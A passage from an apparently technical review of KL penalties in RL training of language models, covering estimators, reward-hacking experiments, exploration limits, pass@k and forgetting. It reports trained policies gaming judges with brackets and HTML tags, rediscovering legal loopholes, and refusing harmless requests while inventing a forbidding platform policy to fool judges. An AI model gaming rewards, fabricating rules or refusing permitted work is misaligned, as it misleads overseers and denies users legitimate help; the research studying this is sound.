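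A KL term can also do the first job. *Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) describes a method that samples a group of responses, multiplies each one's current probability by the exponential of its standardized score, and rescales the results into a target for the policy to match. This is the formula for the optimal policy with β = 1, except that the latest policy replaces the reference. If half the responses are correct, a full round shifts the log-odds between a correct and an incorrect response by 2. A frozen reference would stop the policy there. With the latest policy as the anchor, ten rounds shift the log-odds by at least 20, and the formula sets no limit on the total shift.

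This moving anchor can still be essential for learning. On a toy task where a small transformer earned a reward only for getting a whole ten-token sequence right, the full method reached an error rate of 7.4%, while removing the anchor left it above 99%. Kaddour also found that removing the KL term from a GRPO baseline raised its error rate from 14.5% to 66.6% at a sequence length of seven. These results concern the stability of learning on a toy task, so they provide little evidence about whether a penalty preserves a pretrained language model's knowledge.

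### What makes two values of β comparable

A paper that reports β needs to state the estimator and its placement, for the reasons above. It also needs to state the scale of the reward, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by ten.

In GRPO, the effective strength of the KL penalty varies from prompt to prompt, because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses but does not rescale the KL term. If half the responses to a prompt are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the penalty acts as if β were half its stated value on the original reward scale. If only one response in 16 is correct, the penalty acts as if β were about a quarter of its stated value. When every response earns the same reward, the reward term vanishes and only the KL penalty remains.

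Response length matters most when the penalty is in the reward. At 0.01 nats per token, a 100-token response accumulates 1 nat and a 1,000-token response accumulates 10. With β = 0.1, the longer response is penalized by 1, which cancels the whole reward for a correct answer. A penalty added to the loss token by token doesn't build up this way, because each token's term includes only its own log ratio, not those of later tokens. For the same reason, k1 in the reward matches k2 in the loss when the code treats the whole response as a single action, but not when it applies k2 to each token separately.

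A report of a training run should include the number of steps, because runs usually stop well short of the optimum. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the KL was still rising late in training under every penalty they tried, so the same β gave a different KL at step 40 than at step 180.

The most informative figure is the KL that the run reached, because it reflects all these choices as well as clipping, the learning rate and any adapters. Interpreting it requires details such as whether it is per token or per response, and which prompts and estimator produced it. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues with a true divergence of 1.13, the k1 estimator averaged between 1.12 and 1.14 in each of four runs of 10,000 samples. The averages for the k3 estimator ranged from 0.66 to 0.98, because it depended heavily on rare samples with enormous values. A training log that relies on k3 could therefore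 make a policy look much closer to its reference than it is.

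## Whether a stronger pull prevents reward hacking

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports an early and influential test of whether the KL penalty prevents reward hacking. Measuring hacking requires a true reward to compare with the training reward, and human judgments are too expensive to collect at every step. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans, and called its scores the gold reward. They used this model's labels on pairs of responses to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a policy with RL against one of the smaller models, whose score was the proxy reward, while tracking the gold reward.

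The proxy reward kept rising during training, but the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. If d is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, this curve fitted the RL runs well:

gain in gold reward = d · (a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. With the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.8 when the KL is about 20 nats and falls back to zero at about 148 nats. Larger proxy models and more labels gave better curves.

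Gao and colleagues then added a KL penalty. At any given KL divergence, the penalized runs had a higher proxy reward than the unpenalized ones, but no measurable gain in gold reward. The penalty made runs settle at an earlier point on the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence, so its effect resembled early stopping. They warned that this result might be sensitive to their hyperparameters.

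On this evidence, β can determine where on the curve a run ends, but it doesn't improve the curve. The endpoint can still matter a great deal, because a run that settles at 20 nats is far better than one that continues to 148. But choosing the right β is as hard as choosing when to stop, and both require some way of measuring the true reward.

### Training against an AI judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated this design with language models as judges. The gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, scored responses from 0 to 9. The team trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict its scores, then used GRPO to train policies against those models. For the KL test they chose a 14-billion-parameter judge that scores responses without reasoning first. Its agreement with the gold judge on ordinary responses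 was 0.88, where 1 is perfect.

Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B against this judge with β set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. All five runs ended in similar hacking, with poor scores from the gold judge. They write that policies reached high training scores when β was "larger than 0.01". This may be a slip for "smaller", since a weaker penalty should make high scores easier to reach.

The algorithm may explain why. With GRPO's rescaled rewards and its usual k3 term in the loss, if a response is a single token and a hack beats every alternative, the policy settles where

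√(p(1 − p)) = β(p − p_ref)

If a hack starts out very rare, its probability p ends up at about 1/(1 + β²), which is 99% at β = 0.1. Its starting probability and the size of its reward advantage hardly matter. This is only a rough guide to long responses and assumes the usual estimator, but it suggests that the penalty may have been too weak to matter across the whole sweep.

The same study also showed that a high gold score can itself result from hacking, which limits what gold-reward experiments can establish. When the training judge reasoned before scoring, the gold scores kept rising, but the policy had learned to deceive both judges. It refused harmless requests, made up a platform policy that forbade them, and praised its own refusal. On a creative-writing benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, these responses beat those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. These runs had no KL penalty,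 so they don't show whether one would have helped.

A test with exact answers avoids that problem. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. In one version, a 1.5-billion-parameter judge model was given the correct answer and rated each response for correctness. In the other, a program checked the answer. Both versions also rewarded correct formatting. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

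| Reward and policy size | Before RL | No penalty | KL penalty, β = 0.05 | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| AI judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Program, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Program, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |

Without a penalty, training against the judge nearly destroyed the larger model's accuracy. Ackermann and colleagues saw policies get undeserved high scores from the judge by using excessive brackets and new HTML tags. A modest KL penalty prevented the collapse and left the larger model well above its starting accuracy. For the smaller model, the penalty's apparent benefit of 3.5 points is within the variation between seeds. When a program checked the answers, the same penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points. That model started at only 3%, so it had to move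 far from the reference to do well.

The result for the larger model is striking, but the paper reports runs with different seeds only for the smaller one. The result also doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, because the paper compares policies at the end of training rather than at the same KL. In the 0.5B runs with no penalty, true accuracy peaked early and then fell, so stopping at the peak would have avoided some of the damage.

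Another experiment in the same paper is harder to reconcile with the early-stopping view. Ackermann and colleagues trained policies on general instructions, using reward models trained on GPT-4.1 nano's preferences, and applied early stopping to every method. GPT-4.1 nano also judged the final responses. The 3B policy's win rate against reference answers was 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% without one, while the 1.5B policy's was 27.6% with the penalty and 21.7% without. The penalty therefore seems to have helped in some way that early stopping did not. Part of the advantage may come from tuning, though, because the team tried several values of β and kept the best.

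### Regularizing the gradient instead

Gradient regularization, the most accurate method in the table, does not limit the distance from the reference. It penalizes the squared length of the reward gradient, which measures how steeply the average reward changes with the weights. At each step, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the weights slightly along it, and computes the gradient again on the same responses. It then uses the difference between the two gradients to adjust the update so that training favors flatter regions.

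The idea is that hacks often depend on fine details. A judge may give a wrong answer a high score with certain brackets and a low score without them, although the answer's true quality is the same. Ackermann and colleagues prove that such sharp differences make the proxy reward a worse predictor of preferences. If every pair of responses were similar and differed by at most 0.5 in true reward but by more than 3 in proxy reward, the proxy's average prediction loss would be at least 0.22 above the minimum. If a tenth of the pairs were like this, the loss would be at least 0.022 above the minimum.

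The proof assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly, and text fits neither assumption well. The method could also miss a hack that works across many wordings, because the proxy reward would be flat around it. In the GSM8K runs, however, the gradient grew as hacking began, which supports the basic idea. Ackermann and colleagues argue that periodically moving the reference has a similar flattening effect.

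The comparison with the KL penalty was not perfectly even, because the GSM8K runs used a higher learning rate with gradient regularization, though the strengths of both methods were untuned. Gradient regularization still reached 41.0% on the smaller model, against 24.2% with the KL penalty, and this gap is much larger than the variation between seeds. Gradient regularization can evidently reduce hacking too, and here it worked better than limiting the distance from the reference model.

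### When the reference model already hacks

The penalty offers little protection against hacks that the reference model already produces. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested this kind of hacking with simulated rule systems. They rewrote real regulations without the amendments that had closed known loopholes, then rewarded a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for plans that scored well under the old rules. Their main measure was the share of these loopholes that the model rediscovered.

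In three of these environments, covering insider trading, tax and bankruptcy, the model found an average of 70% of the loopholes with no KL penalty. With β between 0.001 and 0.5, it found 67% to 73%, with no trend. These differences are probably noise, since a change of 10 percentage points in a single environment would move the average by about 3 points. Each run also lasted only ten iterations, so the model probably drifted too little for the penalty to have much effect.

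A further reason may be that the untrained model could already find most of the loopholes. On the full set of 32 historical environments, sampling repeatedly from it found 54% of them, while RL found 61%, so even an infinitely strong pull would have left most of them within reach. In the three-environment test, lowering the sampling temperature to 0.3 cut the share to 57%, more than any KL penalty did, but it did so by making the model's plans less varied.

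Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) show in *Wrong the Same Way* that a strong pull can even preserve hacks that training would otherwise remove. They trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer, the hack. At the KL-regularized optimum, equally rewarded answers keep their starting ratio of probabilities, so the hack's share of accepted answers should stay at its starting average of about 13%.

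Without a penalty, real training did better than this. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, its share fell to about 2.5%. The answer was marked wrong on the other 63 problems, and because the model uses the same weights for every problem, learning to avoid it there also made it less likely on the problem where it was accepted. Raising β to 0.3 removed this benefit completely and cut true accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821.

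The formula for the optimal policy, applied to the starting probabilities that Li and colleagues describe, also gives an accuracy of about 0.82. At this strength, the penalty preserved both the hack and some ordinary mistakes. Wrong answers that the verifier accepts account for roughly 11 points of the shortfall from perfect accuracy, and answers that it rejects account for the other 7.

The pull can help when training would make the hack more common. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, a higher learning rate raised the hack's share by 60 percentage points, and staying near the reference model would have been much better. These effects depend on the learning rate, and the team planted the hacks through supervised training, so the experiment can't show how often either case arises in large models.

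### Rare errors with enormous rewards

A small KL divergence can still allow a large gain in proxy reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail completely when the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows.

For example, suppose the probability that the proxy overrates a response from the reference model by more than t is t⁻³ in a heavy-tailed case and e⁻ᵗ in a light-tailed one. A policy could behave like the reference model except that it draws a small share of its responses from the extreme tail, where the proxy overrates them most.

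| Share drawn from the tail | Tail's probability under the reference | KL (nats) | Gain in mean error, heavy tail | Gain in mean error, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10⁻⁴ | 0.60 | 3.1 | 0.92 |
| 1% | 10⁻⁸ | 0.13 | 7.0 | 0.18 |
| 0.1% | 10⁻¹² | 0.02 | 15 | 0.03 |

In the heavy-tailed case, the gain in proxy reward grows while the KL shrinks toward zero. No β is large enough to prevent this, because the policy can always move a smaller share of its responses further into the tail. In the formula for the optimal policy, the average of exp(r/β) under the reference becomes infinite, so no optimum exists. If the errors are unrelated to quality, the extra proxy reward does not improve the true reward.

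With light-tailed errors, the gain shrinks along with the KL, and a penalty with a large enough β outweighs it. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if these errors are independent of the true reward, weakening the penalty can raise the true reward as high as possible.

They measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors. The heavy-tail argument also can't explain the judge experiments above, because the judges could give only a limited number of points. It applies more naturally to rewards with no upper limit, such as simulated profit or website views. Even there, a model with a limit on response length has a finite set of possible responses, so in practice the argument depends on whether the tail extends far enough for the policy to find it.

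### Chi-squared penalties

One proposed remedy is to replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x)² / π_ref(y|x) − 1

KL averages the log of the probability ratio, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself. For a response that has become 100 times as probable, the log ratio is 4.6 and the ratio is 100. Chi-squared is about 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 in the three rows of the table above, so the policies with the smallest KL have the largest chi-squared penalty.

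Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee from this. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference, and let c be the correlation between them there. The proxy then equals c times the true reward plus √(1 − c²) times an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward. No policy can raise the average of that error by more than √χ², which gives

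true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − c²) · χ²)] / c

For example, suppose a policy has gained 1.5 standard deviations of proxy reward at a chi-squared divergence of 4. If c = 0.9, the true gain is at least 0.70 standard deviations. If c = 0.5, the bound is negative, so it doesn't guarantee any improvement. A chi-squared penalty therefore needs a reasonably accurate proxy. The bound also requires the rewards to have finite variance. Laidlaw and colleagues report less reward hacking with chi-squared than with KL in several realistic settings, including RLHF.

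In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. DPO's loss uses log z, where z is a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. They replace log z with z + log z. The added z is small for responses that have become rarer but large for those that have become much more common. They prove that this change limits overoptimization when the training data cover good responses well, even if coverage of other responses is poor.

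But a chi-squared penalty is just as severe on good responses that start out rare. In the earlier example of a problem that the reference model solves 1% of the time, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 solves it 99.6% of the time under a KL penalty but only 6% of the time under a chi-squared penalty. A chi-squared penalty therefore needs a much smaller coefficient to allow the same learning.

### When the penalty prevents, delays or blocks

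The KL penalty does not depend on whether a response is a hack. Like any other response, a hack becomes the most likely response at the optimum if its extra proxy reward outweighs its low starting probability. Suppose nearly all of the reference model's responses are ordinary wrong answers with a reward of 0. The intended answer has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of one in a thousand, and a hack has a reward of 1.5 and a starting probability of one in a million.

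| β | Ordinary wrong answers | Intended answer | Hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 86.9% | 12.9% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 3.8% | 83.8% | 12.4% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 4.3% | 95.7% |

At β = 0.2, the penalty prevents the hack but also blocks most of the intended learning, while at β = 0.05 the model mostly hacks. The model gives the intended answer more than half the time only when β is between about 0.07 and 0.14, so a developer who is wrong by a factor of two could miss the useful range.

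Below that range, the penalty can still delay the hack. The net incentive to replace ordinary answers with the hack starts at 1.5 and falls by β for every nat the log-odds shift toward the hack. At β = 0.05, the hack is as common as ordinary answers after a shift of 13.8 nats, and the incentive is still 0.81, so the hack continues to spread, but more slowly. If a run ended before the hack became that common, it would look as though the penalty had prevented it, but a longer run with the same β could still fail.

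In this example, a chi-squared penalty works over a far wider range of coefficients than a KL penalty. The intended answer has a majority for any coefficient between about 0.0000005 and 0.001, a factor of 2,000, compared with a factor of two for KL. The range is wider because chi-squared gives much more weight than KL does to the thousandfold difference in rarity between the hack and the intended answer.

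Both penalties favor the intended answer over the hack only if the reference model produces the hack less often. If the reference model produces the hack more often, and the proxy also gives it a higher reward, the optimum favors the hack at every value of the coefficient β under either penalty. Developers would then have to correct the reward or start from a different reference model.

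## How a strong pull limits the learning of new abilities

The KL penalty discourages a correct answer that the reference model almost never gives as much as it discourages an equally rare reward hack. To solve a problem that the reference model nearly always fails, the policy has to make some unlikely text common, and the penalty subtracts β from the reward for each nat of KL divergence this adds.

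### What an unlikely step costs

The reference model may already give high probability to most of the tokens in a new solution. Suppose a solution is 200 tokens long, and the reference would write all of it correctly except at three points, where it picks the right token only 2% of the time. If a mistake at any of the three ruins the answer, the reference solves the problem about eight times in a million. Making the three tokens nearly certain raises the KL divergence from the reference by 3 × ln 50, or about 11.7 nats, with no contribution from the other 197 tokens.

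With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the best possible policy solves this problem 0.1% of the time at β = 0.2, 15% at β = 0.1 and more than 99.9% at β = 0.05. Solutions with more unfamiliar steps need a weaker penalty. If there were six such steps instead of three, β would have to be below about 0.043 for the policy to succeed more than half the time.

GRPO's usual k3 term in the loss only weakly resists making a rare token common, but strongly resists making a common one rare. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) points out that clipping adds to this imbalance. Once the probability of a token from a wrong answer has fallen far enough within a batch, clipping switches off the reward term, but the KL term keeps pushing the probability back up. The penalty therefore mostly keeps the reference model's old choices, including its mistakes, from becoming rare.

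### Critical tokens in addition

Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, studied the problem with a task simple enough that they could follow individual tokens. They trained an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 model from scratch to add numbers of up to N digits and show its working in a fixed format. They then used RL to teach it to add numbers one or two digits longer, rewarding a correct final result with 1 and anything else with 0.

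Before RL, a model trained on numbers of up to seven digits added two seven-digit numbers correctly 98.9% of the time and two eight-digit numbers 48.8% of the time. It never added two nine-digit numbers correctly. When models failed on numbers slightly longer than those in training, it was typically because they dropped a digit while copying the number into their working. For example, a model might write a closing bracket instead of the comma before the last digit, leaving that digit out.

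Vassoyan and colleagues call these decision points critical tokens. An error there almost always ruins the answer, and the pretrained model is much less certain there than elsewhere. They measured certainty on a scale from 0, when every token is equally likely, to 1, when one token has all the probability. Certainty at critical tokens was 0.13 below the average for other tokens in the seven-digit model, and 0.33 below it in a model trained on numbers of up to three digits.

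The standard penalty gives every token's log ratio the same weight, however sure the old model was of its choice. Vassoyan and colleagues' prioritized penalty multiplies each token's log ratio by the old model's certainty raised to a high power, 150 in their main experiment. A certainty of 0.999 gives a weight of 0.86, while 0.87 gives about one in a billion. This keeps the penalty nearly at full strength where the old model was sure and almost removes it at critical tokens.

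In RL on eight-digit addition, the policy trained with the prioritized penalty clearly outperformed the one trained with the standard penalty. The prioritized penalty let the probability of the right choice at critical tokens rise and stay high, while under the standard penalty it often fell back to its starting level.

The comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage, because both runs used a KL coefficient of 5, which is very strong for a maximum reward of 1. Taken at face value, that coefficient lets the optimal policy raise its odds of success by a factor of only 1.2, so the standard penalty with a smaller coefficient might have closed much of the gap. The advantage also looked smaller in a test averaged over nine random seeds, where exponents from 10 to 500 did slightly better than the standard penalty, with wide error margins. The method also helps little where the old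 model is confidently wrong.

Performance dropped drastically at an exponent of 10,000. At that exponent, even a token with a certainty of 0.999 has a weight of only 0.00005, so the penalty almost disappears except where the old model was completely certain. This suggests that the policy still needed some pull on the steps it already performed well, although Vassoyan and colleagues report no run without a penalty to confirm this.

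### Weakening the penalty in larger models

A weaker pull did not help in every experiment with larger models. *Group Pattern Selection Optimization* (2026) trained models to choose among different patterns of reasoning and found that they consistently did better without the penalty. Removing it raised the average score on two mathematics competitions and a science test by 2.4 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1.9 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026), however, the penalty had no noticeable effect on how quickly agents learned.

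Removing the penalty can also stall learning. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained a small Gemma 4 model to write database queries using tools. At β = 0, the policy's entropy, which measures the randomness of its token choices, fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and accuracy soon stopped improving. In another run, β started at 0.005, dropped to 0.001 at step 40 and reached zero at step 80. That run's entropy fell more slowly, and its accuracy kept improving well past the point where the first run had stalled.

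*GUI-Libra* (2026) reports a similar loss of entropy when agents were trained to operate graphical interfaces without a KL penalty. Offline test scores also became less predictive of success on live tasks. A policy that always makes the same choices stops discovering alternatives, so a small penalty early in training may help it find new solutions.

In *Where to Look* (2026), weakening the penalty further reduced performance on a task that required exploring a scene and reaching a target viewpoint. The model's success rate fell from 24.8% after SFT to 15.0% after GRPO at β = 0.05, and to 9.4% at β = 0.01. RL was evidently moving the policy in a harmful direction, and the weaker penalty let it move further.

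### Why many reasoning recipes dropped the penalty

Kaddour notes that DeepSeekMath, which introduced GRPO in 2024, kept a KL penalty toward a reference policy such as the SFT model. Two prominent open recipes from 2025, DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, removed it. In *Recent reasoning research*, a 2025 survey published on Interconnects, Lambert explains that a base model must change a lot to become a reasoning model, including learning to write much longer responses. With verifiable rewards, there is also no learned reward model to over-optimize.

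Open-Reasoner-Zero reported that training was most stable and final performance was best without a KL term. Lambert agreed with removing the penalty for base models, but thought the penalty could still help when RLVR starts from a model that already follows instructions.

Another reason to remove the KL penalty is that the frozen reference model takes up memory and has to process every response, as *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) points out. *Learning When to Think* (2026) set the penalty's weight, β, to zero because its policy had to learn to answer quickly or stop reasoning early, which the starting model rarely did.

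*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model for coding and agent tasks, describes the same choice in large-scale training. Its developers removed the KL term from reasoning RL "to accelerate RL improvement", and their objective for coding and search agents has no KL term either. The report's β = 2 limits the mismatch between the training and sampling software and is not a KL coefficient.

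According to Lambert, Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 also use no KL penalty or reference policy. The older Kimi k1.5 used a form of mirror descent, which keeps each update close to the latest policy rather than a frozen one.

*Tmax* (2026) is a recipe for training agents that work through a computer's command line. Lambert, who worked on the project, says that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the team chose β = 0. Runs then often collapsed after 300 steps. The team stabilized training by sampling more responses per task, computing the model's output layer at higher numerical precision and making the agents' test environments more reliable. In some cases, the more reliable environments let runs train smoothly to 1,000 steps instead of collapsing at 300.

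Training was stable when agents took fewer than five turns, but became increasingly unstable when they took more than ten. Lambert concludes that the main danger in such training is now drift between the policy being updated and the one that generated the responses. Newer methods therefore ignore tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two policies. Like clipping, this doesn't limit the total distance the model moves from its starting point.

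### The dispute over pass@k

A higher score after RL could mean that the model solves new problems, or that it solves the same problems more reliably. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, its pass@1 is 1% and its pass@256 is 92%. If RL raises the success rate to 90%, pass@1 rises by 89 percentage points, but pass@256 rises by only about 8, to almost 100%.

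To estimate pass@k, researchers draw n responses, count the number c that are correct, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. With one correct response out of four, half of the possible pairs include it, so pass@2 is 0.5.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The RL models did better with few attempts per problem, but the starting models generally caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL version by about 9 points with 128 attempts per problem. On the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 competition, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, while its RL version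 solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

Yue and colleagues also ran their own training without a KL penalty. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on competition-level mathematics, in percent.

| GRPO steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
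| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The range of problems the policy could solve shrank steadily, even though no KL penalty kept it close to the base model. The base model also overtook the released DAPO model, which had trained without a penalty.

Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. This is odd because a penalty should help preserve the base model's variety, and one this weak should have little effect. The gap may be due to chance differences between runs. If it is real, training without the penalty preserved more of the policy's range, but not enough to match the base model.

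Some results did not show this narrowing. On an easier benchmark, 150 steps of GRPO raised pass@256 from 96.2% to 97.2%, and three of the five other algorithms ended slightly above the base model's pass@256 on the competition-level test problems. Yue and colleagues also argue that the RL models' reasoning was already likely under the base model, but they tested this on responses to only two problems. Training a similar base model on a stronger model's solutions raised its whole pass@k curve, so the network itself could learn more.

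One reply is that Yue and colleagues tested RL where it had little to add. In controlled experiments, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that RL raised pass@128 above the base model's only when pretraining had covered the task lightly and the RL problems were at the edge of the model's competence. Mathematics and code, the main subjects of the dispute, are well covered in pretraining.

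*AuXSpec* (2026) provides a strong counterexample from a less common task, writing formal specifications for programs. On 300 problems, a 27-billion-parameter model solved 96.3% within 256 attempts after RL, while the SFT model it started from solved 85.7%. The RL model solved 33 problems that the SFT model did not, and missed only one that the SFT model solved. It also solved more problems in eight attempts than the SFT model did in 256. But the gap between them narrowed from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, so the SFT model might solve some of the 33 problems with more attempts.

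*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) is closer to Yue and colleagues' view. It divides the gains from RL into finishing within the token limit, answering more reliably and solving new problems, and finds that the last is rare. It counts a problem as new only if the base model finished eight attempts and got them all wrong. This test can count existing abilities as new, since a model that solves a problem 5% of the time will still fail eight times in a row about 66% of the time. If newly solved problems are rare even by this lenient standard, most of the gains it measured probably came from existing ability.

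These three comparisons are between an RL model and its starting model, not between values of β. They provide evidence about whether RL can add abilities, but don't show how much a penalty would limit this.

### Whether removing the penalty is enough

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* notes that at β = 0 the objective no longer refers to the base model. But the policy still learns only from responses it generates, and at first it generates them almost exactly as the base model would. If every response to a problem is wrong, they all earn the same reward, and the policy learns nothing from that problem under GRPO at any β.

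The starting model produces the 200-token solution eight times in a million. If training returns to the problem 100 times and samples 16 responses each time, and if the policy doesn't improve in the meantime, the chance of sampling at least one correct response is about 1.3%. The best possible policy at β = 0.05 would solve the problem almost every time, but a real run would probably never find the solution, and lowering β to zero would not change that.

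Yue and colleagues explain their results similarly. They argue that there are so many possible responses that training depends on the pretrained model to produce sensible ones, and that most random departures from its usual output are nonsense that earns no reward. Sampling 32 responses per problem during training instead of 8 raised pass@k slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k. It also scored higher when they made the trained model's output as random as the base model's.

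The same limit appears in agent training. The Tmax team's 9-billion-parameter model made 32 attempts at each task but solved only about 60% of the tasks at least once. The training code discarded the rest because tasks with no successes provided no learning signal.

A policy can still move beyond its starting range gradually, because practice on one problem changes the weights it uses for others. Suppose easier problems teach the policy to choose each of the three critical tokens 20% of the time instead of 2%. It would then solve the original problem 0.8% of the time, and a batch of 16 responses would have a 12% chance of including a correct one. RL could then reinforce the solution directly. A strong penalty could stop this progress partway. On an easier problem that depends on only one such token, the optimal policy under the penalty would choose that token less than 20% of the time if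 β were above about 0.4.

This would explain why problems at the edge of a model's competence are so useful. It also fits earlier work, cited in *AuXSpec*, in which prolonged RL expanded the range of solvable problems most where the starting model was weak.

Agents can also get information from their environment that the starting model could not have supplied. After training on command-line tasks without a penalty, the Tmax model learned to use the terminal for geometry problems, and its score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 72.2% to 93.3% with the terminal available. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* reports that a 4-billion-parameter model's pass@8 on multi-turn tasks rose from 36.9% after SFT to 66.1% after RL with the paper's new method. Neither result settles the dispute, since the starting models might have solved many of the same problems if given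 hundreds of attempts.

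## Whether the pull preserves earlier abilities

Training a model on a new task can make it worse at old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. InstructGPT was an early example in RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues called its lower benchmark scores an alignment tax, meaning a drop in performance from making a model follow instructions, and noted that developers might not adopt a method that caused a large drop.

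"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" tested whether a stronger KL penalty would restore the abilities that a 1.3-billion-parameter model lost during RL. The experiment removed the pretraining data from the RL updates, used the pretrained GPT-3 model as the reference, and tried values of β up to 2.0, a hundred times the default. Scores on two reading-comprehension benchmarks, DROP and SQuAD, still didn't fully recover, and the reward dropped significantly.

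Mixing pretraining data into RL training worked better than strengthening the KL penalty. Ouyang and colleagues used eight times as many pretraining examples as RL episodes and multiplied the pretraining gradient by 27.8. On the 1.3B model, any multiplier of at least 20 restored the lost scores with little loss of reward. Some other tasks recovered only partly, and the researchers warned that this method could bring back undesirable behavior found in the pretraining text.

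The difference probably arose because the penalty applied only to prompts from OpenAI's customers, while pretraining text covers a much wider range of material.

### Distance as a predictor of forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under any training method. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and trained a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can. For each task they compared SFT with RL across many hyperparameter settings. The RL runs rewarded only success and had no KL penalty. The researchers then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks of abilities such as common sense and coding, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

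As the RL models improved at the new task, their scores on the old ones stayed almost unchanged. SFT models that reached the same accuracy on the new task lost much more of their earlier performance. The gap was widest in mathematics, where even a small gain from SFT came with a sharp drop on the old tasks.

To find out why, the team built a task small enough to train on hundreds of times. They first trained a three-layer network to classify both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it further on only the digits, to tell odd from even, and measured forgetting by how much worse it became at classifying clothing. Any even label counted as correct for a picture of an even digit, so many different policies could solve the task perfectly.

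When Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned networks on the digit task, the SFT and RL runs fell on a single curve. A quadratic fit explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and the same kind of fit explained 71% in the language models. In the small network, measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%, and changes in internal activations explained 52% to 55%.

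This rule uses the forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), whereas the KL penalty uses the reverse KL. An example shows how much either can vary between equally accurate policies. Suppose the original network assigns a probability of 18% to each of the five even labels and 2% to each odd label when shown an even digit.

| Policy after training | Accuracy | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
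| Divides 99% equally among the even labels | 99% | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Gives "0" 97% and the other even labels 2% in total | 99% | 2.51 | 1.54 |

One of the SFT runs used training data that labeled every even digit "0" and every odd digit "1", which pushed the network toward something like the second policy. In the small network, reverse KL predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.93, almost as well as forward KL, so the usual penalty at least acts on a closely related quantity.

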